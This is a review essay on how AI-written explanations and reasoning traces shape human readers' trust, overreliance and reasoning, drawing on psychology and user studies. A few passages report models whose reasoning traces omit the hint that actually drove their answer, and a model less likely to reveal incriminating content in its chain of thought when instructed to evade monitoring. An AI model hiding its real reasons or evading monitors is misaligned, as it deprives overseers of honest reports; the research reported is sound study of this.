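# How AI-written explanations change the reasoning of the people who read them

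## What an AI-written explanation is, and how its effect on a reader is measured

An AI-written explanation is text in which an AI system gives reasons for an answer. Chatbots built on large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, now routinely give such reasons. For example, someone who asks whether a mole needs a doctor's attention gets a recommendation and a paragraph explaining it. The stated reasons may or may not have played a part in producing the answer. Either way, they can affect what readers believe and how much they use their own knowledge to decide.

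The effect matters most where someone is supposed to check the AI's output, such as a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis or a bank employee reviewing a suggested refusal. Many experiments on such people count how often they follow the AI's suggestion, which leaves out other effects on their reasoning. For example, a doctor can reject the suggested diagnosis and still spend the rest of the appointment on the symptoms the AI mentioned.

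### The forms readers meet

The older field of explainable AI dealt mostly with systems that did one job, such as scoring loan applications, and could not describe their work in words. Its explanations were structured displays. A feature-importance score shows how much each input raised or lowered the result. For example, an applicant's income might add 12 points and two late payments might subtract 20. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most affected its classification. These feature-based explanations are approximations, but engineers compute them from the system's behaviour, and they are recognisable as readouts.

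Language models generate explanations in prose. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model generates after it has answered, such as when a user types "why?" under a chatbot's reply. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its final answer. It may contain a first attempt, a correction and a check of the arithmetic. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace that users see in its place.

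Developers train models to produce traces because doing so improves the answers. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) point out in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* that nobody designs traces to persuade. Post-hoc explanations, by contrast, are written for a reader. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) speculate in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that this makes them overly persuasive, because developers tune models on human ratings and people rate satisfying answers highly.

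*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from its "representation", the form in which a user sees it. A solution can appear as one chain of steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a list of subproblems, and a reader may find an error easily in one layout and miss it in another.

### What the main products show in late 2026

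Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace from developers who build on their models, and offer a summary instead. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, as it stood in late November 2026, the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". The summary is written by a different model from the one that answers the question. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the field is empty unless the developer requests a summary. In the Claude app, users can read a summary by opening a "Thinking" section above the reply, according to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Occasionally the text breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable, because the company's safety systems have flagged something in it.

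Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement. Developers get only the final output by default, but can switch on what Google calls "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts". OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from June 2026, before GPT-6, also says that summaries are available on request but raw reasoning is not. In its example, the model is asked for the capital of France and gives a one-sentence answer. The summary is four sentences long and mostly about style, including the thought that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm".

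OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the levels of thinking a user can choose, but not the reasoning text that appears on screen. In early 2025, when ChatGPT began to show more of the o3-mini model's reasoning, TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quoted people who were disappointed that the text was still a summary.

Palod and colleagues used full traces from DeepSeek R1, a model that exposes its intermediate text. Users of Claude or Gemini read at most a summary, so the results for full traces apply to them only indirectly. The same experiment had a separate group that saw summaries.

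### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing, whatever the cause was. Suppose a model picks option C on a multiple-choice question because every earlier answer in the conversation was C, and then generates a neat derivation of C. The derivation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation ("C was the answer to all the others") would sound unconvincing, but it would be far more useful because the reader would know to distrust the answer.

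Researchers test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could influence its answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

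Those models are now old, and a planted hint is an unusual cause for an answer. Traces may disclose more when the task is hard and the model needs the intermediate text to make progress. But newer evidence is not particularly reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This finding comes largely from tests in which the company instructs the model to evade monitoring.

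Even a complete trace can mislead a reader who judges the answer by the quality of the trace. Palod and colleagues cite experiments, several from their own group, in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. A summary can also mislead, either because it accurately reports a trace that misrepresents the computation or because it omits the one line that would have revealed the problem.

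Readers can't directly see how an AI reached its answer, and their impressions are a poor substitute. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each question whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated full traces "helpful" 56.5% of the time and post-hoc explanations 83.0% of the time. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the post-hoc explanations after R1 answered, so they played no part in producing R1's answers.

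### The case for showing reasons

The hope behind these displays is that wrong answers tend to rest on bad reasons, so readers who see the reasons will catch the bad ones and reject the answers that depend on them. Anthropic tells users of the Claude app that reading the summary "can be valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion", and lawmakers who require explanations of automated decisions have a similar hope. Chen and colleagues expect more from traces than from older explanations because traces contain self-checks and inconsistencies, which a reader could take as signs that the answer is unreliable.

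Readers can find a flaw in an AI's reasoning from its explanation only if the flaw appears in the text. If a stray hint led the AI to its answer and the explanation leaves the hint out, careful reading won't reveal it. Readers also have to be able to recognise the flaw (the experiments on displayed chains of thought address how well people follow them) and think that looking for it is worth the effort. Lim and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, and that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

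Any benefit should therefore go to readers who know enough about the subject to judge an explanation but can't solve the problem unaided. To study this group, Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They assumed that such people could follow a solution but could rarely produce one.

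### Persuading readers and informing them

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Discrimination is the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, which is different from a general readiness to accept them. An explanation can change a reader's readiness to accept AI answers without changing their ability to judge them.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and readers accept or refuse each one. With no explanation, they accept 25 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. With explanation A, they accept 35 right answers and 25 wrong ones. With explanation B, they accept 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. A decision is correct if the reader accepts a right answer or refuses a wrong one.

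| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |

With explanation A, readers accept 50% more answers than before but make the same number of correct decisions, because they accept 10 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The explanation persuades them without helping them tell which answers to trust. An experimenter who counted only acceptances would rank A above B.

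Suppose half of all the answers are right, and readers accept a share *h* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Their share of correct decisions is then ½*h* + ½(1 − *f*), which equals ½ + ½(*h* − *f*), so it depends only on the difference between *h* and *f*.

That holds for an even split. Suppose instead that the AI is right 90 times out of 100 and the acceptance rates stay the same. Correct decisions rise from 52 with no explanation to 68 with explanation A, but only because readers agree more often with a system that is usually right. They also accept five of the ten wrong answers, up from three, which overall accuracy doesn't show. That tradeoff may be fine for a casual user, but it is bad for someone whose job is to catch the errors.

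Palod and colleagues avoided the problem by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. People who saw the answer alone accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. With a full reasoning trace, the figures were 75.0% and 54.0%. This matches the pattern of explanation B, but it doesn't fit well with the claim in the paper's abstract that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. People shown one-sided post-hoc explanations accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones, a pattern between those of A and B.

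The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 41.9% among people who saw traces and 47.3% among people who saw no explanation, the highest of any group. Each group had 25 people, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, and I would not rely much on the exact ranking.

### Refusing the answer and keeping the reasons

Acceptance counts record only the reader's decision, so they can miss changes in the reader's thinking. For example, a bank's AI might recommend refusing a loan. It estimates a 30% chance of default and lists its reasons: a short time in the current job, a high credit-card balance and two late payments. The loan officer disagrees and approves the loan. If the officer is right, this is a productive override, meaning that a person correctly rejected a wrong AI recommendation, and it counts as a success on every measure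 in the table above.

The officer may still have reasoned worse than without the explanation. Anchoring means the reader's judgment stays closer to the AI's starting point than the evidence warrants. For example, an officer who would have estimated a risk of 8% from the file alone settles on 20% and charges the borrower a higher rate. Narrowing means the reader considers fewer possibilities or reasons than without the explanation. Here the officer finds a good reply to each of the three listed items but never asks about savings. Replacement means the reader uses the AI's reasons instead of forming their own or using what they already know. The officer has met the applicant and knows that a better-paid contract starts next month, yet decides the case on job tenure, card balance and late payments.

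An explanation can replace an officer's own reasoning without narrowing it. An officer who would have thought of two factors unaided, but now weighs the AI's three, is considering more factors and may still overlook the contract. Using the AI's list isn't necessarily a mistake, because that list may be better. To show harm, an experimenter has to compare the officer with similar officers who never saw the explanation. The experimenter also needs a record of more than their yes-or-no decisions: the risk they estimated, the factors they wrote down, or what they did with a fact that the AI lacked.

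Chen and colleagues used the last of these approaches. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted, from ratings of education and experience, whether a candidate would be hired. In the second half of the task, they also received a rating of personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that set the correct outcomes, and were told explicitly that the AI did not have it. The extra rating improved the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, 16.2 points among those who also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw a long one. In that half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without the reasoning and a little over 81% of the time with it.

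The paper concludes that the displayed reasoning displaced people's own knowledge. The effect is modest, and part of it may arise because the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when relying on the AI helped, which left them less room to improve. Participants also made their own decision before seeing each recommendation, and the paper takes this to rule out anchoring. The recommendation could not affect that first decision, but the final one could still move too far towards the AI's, which is anchoring in the sense used here. An accuracy score also cannot distinguish a participant who lost sight of personality fit from one who considered it and deferred to the AI anyway.

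## Psychological theories of why a rejected explanation can still matter

Psychologists were studying how rejected information continues to affect people long before chatbots existed. Participants in their experiments read text written by humans and did not have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. The results still give several reasons to expect that a loan officer who overrules an AI will be influenced by the factors it listed, which were job tenure, card balance and late payments. The claims about the officer below are inferred from that older work. Two newer theories come from research on people who make decisions with AI advice, and they mostly address whether people check the advice at all.

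### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told students that they had done well or badly at a novel task, then revealed that the scores were random. The scores continued to affect how the students saw their own ability. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) asked whether the same happens with a theory about the world, and whether explaining the theory makes it harder to give up.

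In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and each one's choices on a test of risk-taking. For half the students the successful firefighter took risks, and for the other half he played safe. A third of the students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. The experimenters told these students, and another third who had written nothing, that both cases were invented and that chance had decided which version they saw. Everyone then predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table gives the difference between those two predictions in percentage points. A plus sign means the students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

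| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the cases were invented | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap would have been about zero if the students had completely discarded the invented cases. It was nearly twice as large among students who had written an explanation as among those who had not. Students also estimated the two groups' scores on the original test, which was a more direct measure. Explaining made a smaller difference to these estimates, and that difference could have been due to chance.

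Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation, once someone has made it, no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has pictured a brave firefighter saving a family while a timid one stands by can find a link between risk-taking and success plausible without a case study. In the first experiment, students who wrote down a general principle linking the two kept more of their belief than students who only restated the details of the two cases. The second experiment did not clearly replicate this result. One participant, who had read that risk-takers succeed, warned the experimenters that nobody could be persuaded of the opposite.

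Some of this persistence may be reasonable, since even an invented example can draw attention to a real cause. But the two halves of the sample moved in opposite directions, so at least one moved the wrong way.

For the loan officer, the theory predicts that general reasons will last longest. An officer who reads "People new to a job are the first to be laid off" but approves this applicant anyway could still be influenced by that reason when judging the next ten. A bare "four months in current job" should fade sooner. However, the students came up with their own explanations, while the officer only reads one. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, suggest that the effect depends on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. If so, reading an argument could have a similar effect.

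### Supposing that the answer is true

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the possibility is true to see how well it fits the evidence, and that this assumption changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, in ways that favor the possibility over its alternatives.

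On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should be enough, even if they write nothing, and following an AI's argument may be such a task. To see why a short time in a job counts against an applicant, the officer has to imagine the applicant defaulting. Tešić and Hahn summarise research in which merely being given an explanation raised people's confidence in a claim. An officer who reads the AI's reasons but rejects its advice should therefore be less sure of the approval than one who never read them, and should also have considered fewer alternatives, which is the narrowing effect.

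### Retracted facts

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard near a short circuit. Some students later read that the cupboard had been empty. The students then answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. Those who had read the correction, 80% of whom remembered it, still gave an average of 3.4 answers that drew on the paint and gas or on careless storage, compared with 3.9 among students who had seen no correction.

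A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and gave an average of only 1.1 such answers. Reading about the materials was evidently not enough; the materials had to explain the fire. When the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all the students blamed the materials, so counting only the answers to that question would have missed most of the effect.

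In a second experiment, with 81 students, a correction alone again made almost no difference (4.1 answers, against 4.3 without it). Other students read the correction and also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. They gave 2.6 such answers, close to the 2.1 from students who had never read about paint and gas in the warehouse. However, they still mentioned the paint and gas themselves almost as often as the students who were given no other cause.

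Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, after a better-known article that the same pair published in 1994. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers. The effect was less than half its original size (0.69 standard deviations, down from 1.52). They also describe an earlier attempt by other researchers that found no difference between the groups, but the comparison group in that attempt also read a sentence mentioning the paint and gas, which may have given them the same idea.

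In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who were warned in detail beforehand that retracted information can keep influencing them relied on it less, but did not stop relying on it. A general reminder that facts are not always checked helped less. Many chatbots display a similar general notice that AI can make mistakes, which probably does little to protect readers from the influence of explanations they have rejected.

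Continued influence matters most when one of the AI's reasons is false. Suppose the AI cites two late payments to explain a loan applicant's high risk score, but the late payments were a clerical error. A loan officer who learns only about the error still needs an explanation for the score, and may keep thinking the applicant is careless with money. If the officer also learns that someone mistyped the applicant's income, that explains the score, and the officer should rely less on the late payments.

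### Starting points and surface impressions

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the number was higher or lower than the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries, then estimated that percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. People had judged the number too high or too low before they gave their estimate, so it influenced them even after they had rejected it. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

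People anchored on the wheel's number even though it came with no reasons, so an officer could also anchor on the AI's 30% without an explanation. An explanation might strengthen the anchoring by adding more numbers, such as 20 points off for late payments.

People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Someone who reads the first few lines of a reasoning trace and guesses its conclusion might make a similar mistake.

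Readers can mistake a long explanation for a good one. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and separately Shelly Chaiken, argued that people who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to assess a message judge it by surface features, such as the number of arguments or the apparent expertise of the source. Ease of reading may have a similar effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a month-long study of AI conversations, reviews research in which repetition made claims easier to process and therefore more believable, even to people who knew the subject.

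Surface features should have little effect on someone who rejected the AI's answer after reading its reasons closely and finding them weak. But the officer who approves the loan because of the applicant's new contract may never have assessed the AI's reasons, and could still take a long list of them as a sign that there is nothing else to look into.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the idea that overreliance is an inevitable bias. They argue that people choose, often without deliberating, between going along with the AI and doing the work of checking its answer or solving the problem alone. The choice, they say, depends on how much effort that work takes and how much a right answer is worth.

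Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a careful check always produces the right answer. If a right answer pays 50 cents, checking earns an extra 10 cents on average. If it pays one cent, checking earns an extra fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

The researchers tested the idea in five maze experiments with 731 online workers. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no difference in the smallest, which were 10 by 10, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve those themselves. The researchers had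 also predicted a reduction in 25 by 25 mazes but did not find a clear one.

Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlighting and were no better than giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the AI's wrong answers, but only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

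In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more for highlighting in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, although highlighting had not clearly reduced overreliance in either. People may therefore value an explanation without using it to catch errors.

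These experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, and their explanations showed the AI's complete path. A chatbot's paragraph takes effort to follow, as the written directions did, but it can also leave out steps.

The maze experiments recorded which exit people chose, so they show little about what a reader keeps from an explanation after rejecting it. Extended to the loan officer, the account suggests that the officer uses the AI's three reasons because this takes less effort than coming up with a separate list, and stops looking once the case seems settled. If so, an officer with more at stake would look further.

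### Whether the explanation can settle the question

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path through a maze, for example, is much quicker to check than to find. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a reader verify an AI's answer about his birthplace, whether or not the sentence caused that answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability for a single decision.

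Their example of an unhelpful explanation involves an AI that wrongly labels a film review positive. The AI highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights may be faithful, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To check the label, a reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task. The loan officer is worse off, because even reading the whole file can't establish whether an applicant will default.

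Fok and Weld apply the argument to 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, no such gain could be credited to the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were published, and knowing the results could have influenced their decisions. The medium mazes are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument, because highlighting the path did not clearly reduce overreliance there, even though tracing a highlighted path is easier than solving the maze.

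Checking an explanation can also expose an error without showing the right answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the reader knows the path is wrong but not which exit is right. Sometimes the AI's answer is right even though its stated reason is wrong, and a reader who rejects the answer because of the reason makes a new mistake.

A reader who catches a bad argument may therefore have nothing to put in its place. The students who learned only that the cupboard was empty were in a similar position, and they kept using the paint and gas in their reasoning. If the same happens with AI text, explanations that are easy to check could reduce overreliance, but readers who reject an explanation could still think along the same lines as the AI.

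### Observations that would separate the accounts

Comparing only the officers who refuse the AI's advice would be a misleading test of these ideas, because an explanation affects who refuses. If it persuades the hesitant officers, those who still refuse will be the most confident, and the explanation will appear to have had no effect on them.

A fairer experiment would give two groups of officers a wrong recommendation, with reasons for only one group, and then withdraw it. A third group would see only the applicant's file. The experimenter would record each officer's risk estimate, the factors they list, the documents they open and their decisions on later applicants without AI advice. Since having advice withdrawn isn't quite the same as refusing it, a second version could use recommendations so plainly wrong that nearly everyone refuses them. Each account predicts a different result when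 the experimenter changes one more condition.

| Account | What the experimenter varies | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief perseverance | Whether the reasons state general principles or restate the file | General principles affect decisions on later applicants more |
| Supposing the answer is true | Whether officers also argue for the opposite outcome | Officers who do so open more documents and list more factors |
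| Continued influence | Whether a false reason is only withdrawn or also replaced by another cause | Officers use the false reason much less when they have another cause |
| Anchoring | The AI's risk figure, with the same reasons or none | Estimates follow the figure, even without reasons |
| Length as a cue | Extra text that adds no new reason | Officers who read more text add fewer factors of their own |
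| Cost and benefit of checking | Payment for accurate decisions | Better-paid officers check more and keep less of the AI's reasoning |
| Verifiability | Access to documents that prove or disprove each reason | Decisions improve only where the documents settle the question |

Two of these accounts conflict most directly on the effect of payment. Maze participants accepted fewer wrong answers when right ones paid more, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that payment did not reduce anchoring. Both findings could hold for AI advice, because the maze participants were choosing among exits and Tversky and Kahneman's were estimating a number. If so, paying loan officers for accuracy would lead them to reject more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but their estimates of an applicant's risk would still be too close to the AI's estimate of 30%.

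## Experiments that count which AI answers people accept

Most experiments on AI explanations record whether people accept the AI's answer. They don't collect the risk estimates, lists of factors or later decisions that would show what readers keep from an explanation. Each participant reads a question, sees the AI's answer and gives a final answer. One group sees the AI's answer alone, and another sees it with an explanation. The experimenters know which of the AI's answers are wrong, often because they chose questions on which the AI made a set number of errors, so they can count how often each group accepts right and wrong answers.

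In a common variation, participants give an answer before they see the AI's, and the experimenter counts how often they switch. The tasks are short and rarely need expertise, so researchers can recruit hundreds of people online.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers alike

Early studies often credited explanations with making people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually far better at the task than the people it advised. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time when they saw the AI's predictions and highlighted words. The AI alone was more accurate than either, at 87.0%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from it.

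Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the LSAT questions. In all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

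In a pilot with beer reviews, the researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite verdict. This made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than one-sided highlighting did, but their overall accuracy was lower. In the main study, a version that highlighted evidence for both verdicts only when the AI was unsure also brought no significant gain.

Explanations written by chatbots have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and replies from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. Each participant saw a mixture. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether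 it was right or wrong. People were also more confident in their final answers, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, when the reply included an explanation, sources or both.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. The 320 participants each made 20 predictions from a short table of facts, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it had finished.

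People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive version had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant. The extreme version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, raised agreement less, although the researchers had predicted it would have the largest effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

In an exploratory breakdown by Marusich and colleagues, acceptance of wrong AI predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This may explain how people could follow a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. If the AI is right 70% of the time and acceptance of both right and wrong predictions rises by 5 percentage points, accuracy gains 3.5 points from the right predictions and loses 1.5 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 2 points.

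A gain of 2 points would be hard to detect in groups of 80 people who each made 20 decisions. The experiment therefore can't rule out that explanations made people slightly more accurate by leading them to defer more often to an AI that was usually right. It gives some evidence against the larger gain that would come from people spotting the AI's errors.

Marusich and colleagues note that their result fits a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. That analysis found that older kinds of explanation, such as feature-importance scores, often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did.

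### Explanations that helped people catch errors

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers with these explanations than with consistent ones or with no explanation at all. Advocates of showing reasons hope for this effect, since a wrong answer without an explanation would have given readers no contradiction to notice.

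However, the researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally in the chatbots' text rather than adding them at random. The questions that led a chatbot to contradict itself may have differed in other ways. For example, readers may already have had doubts about those questions.

Sources also made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. Readers can click on a source and check it, but supporting details from the model that wrote the answer are only as reliable as the answer itself. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the participants looked for sources to check its answers.

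Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for AI-written explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The table shows how often each group of 20 students chose the right answer when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

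| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right: chose its answer | AI wrong: found the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The human explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so their quality may partly explain that experiment's weaker results in 2021.

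The groups were small, though, and the participants all had backgrounds in science or engineering. Cohen and colleagues report identical statistical test results for overall accuracy and error correction, probably by a copying mistake. Separate comparisons between the groups also show the large difference in accuracy, but it is unclear whether the difference in error correction is statistically significant.

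The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which 100 students had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% among students who saw the probability of each option. The differences in error correction across the groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = .055), and the groups with AI help did not differ significantly in accuracy.

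Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because both are in words, while readers have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify, since readers can compare an LSAT argument directly with the passage. But the two experiments also used different AI models, and Claude's explanations of the puzzles may have been worse.

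### How closely people read

Readers can't find a mistake in an explanation they skip. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants barely looked at them. The participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. For some of them, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the AI and the data. Of the participants who were shown this instruction, 87% didn't follow it.

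The test was harder to pass than it sounds, because it appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, and that failing the test did not mean people were neglecting the task. But participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

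Skimming an explanation when you already agree with its conclusion saves time, and participants who did so still performed reasonably well. Skimming is riskier for someone whose job is to check the AI. If the checker and the AI have made the same mistake, their agreement removes the main reason to read the explanation closely, even though it might contain the clue that both are wrong.

The 283 participants in the analysis saw either no explanation, highlighted data, a bar chart or a written description. All three kinds of explanation contained the same information about how much each fact, such as a student's grades, had counted toward the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, their odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with the written description as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect.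 Since the content was the same, a longer or more elaborate presentation may be persuasive in itself.

That interpretation is uncertain for two reasons. The estimate for written explanations is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 22. The researchers also collected the data in two rounds. The groups with no explanation or highlighting took part in the first, when the researchers set the AI's predictions by hand, and the other two groups took part in the second, when a real model made them. Some of the difference could therefore come from the predictions.

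Across all formats, people switched in 48% of cases when the AI was right to disagree and in 34% when it was wrong. Among people with no previous experience of AI who read the written explanations, these figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so the text persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. For people with experience, they were 51.1% and 36.9%. These breakdowns are descriptive and some of the subgroups may be small, but they again suggest that people can accept more AI answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

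### Separating the explanation from the answer

Someone who sees an AI's answer and its explanation together could be responding to either. To separate the two effects, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The students could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

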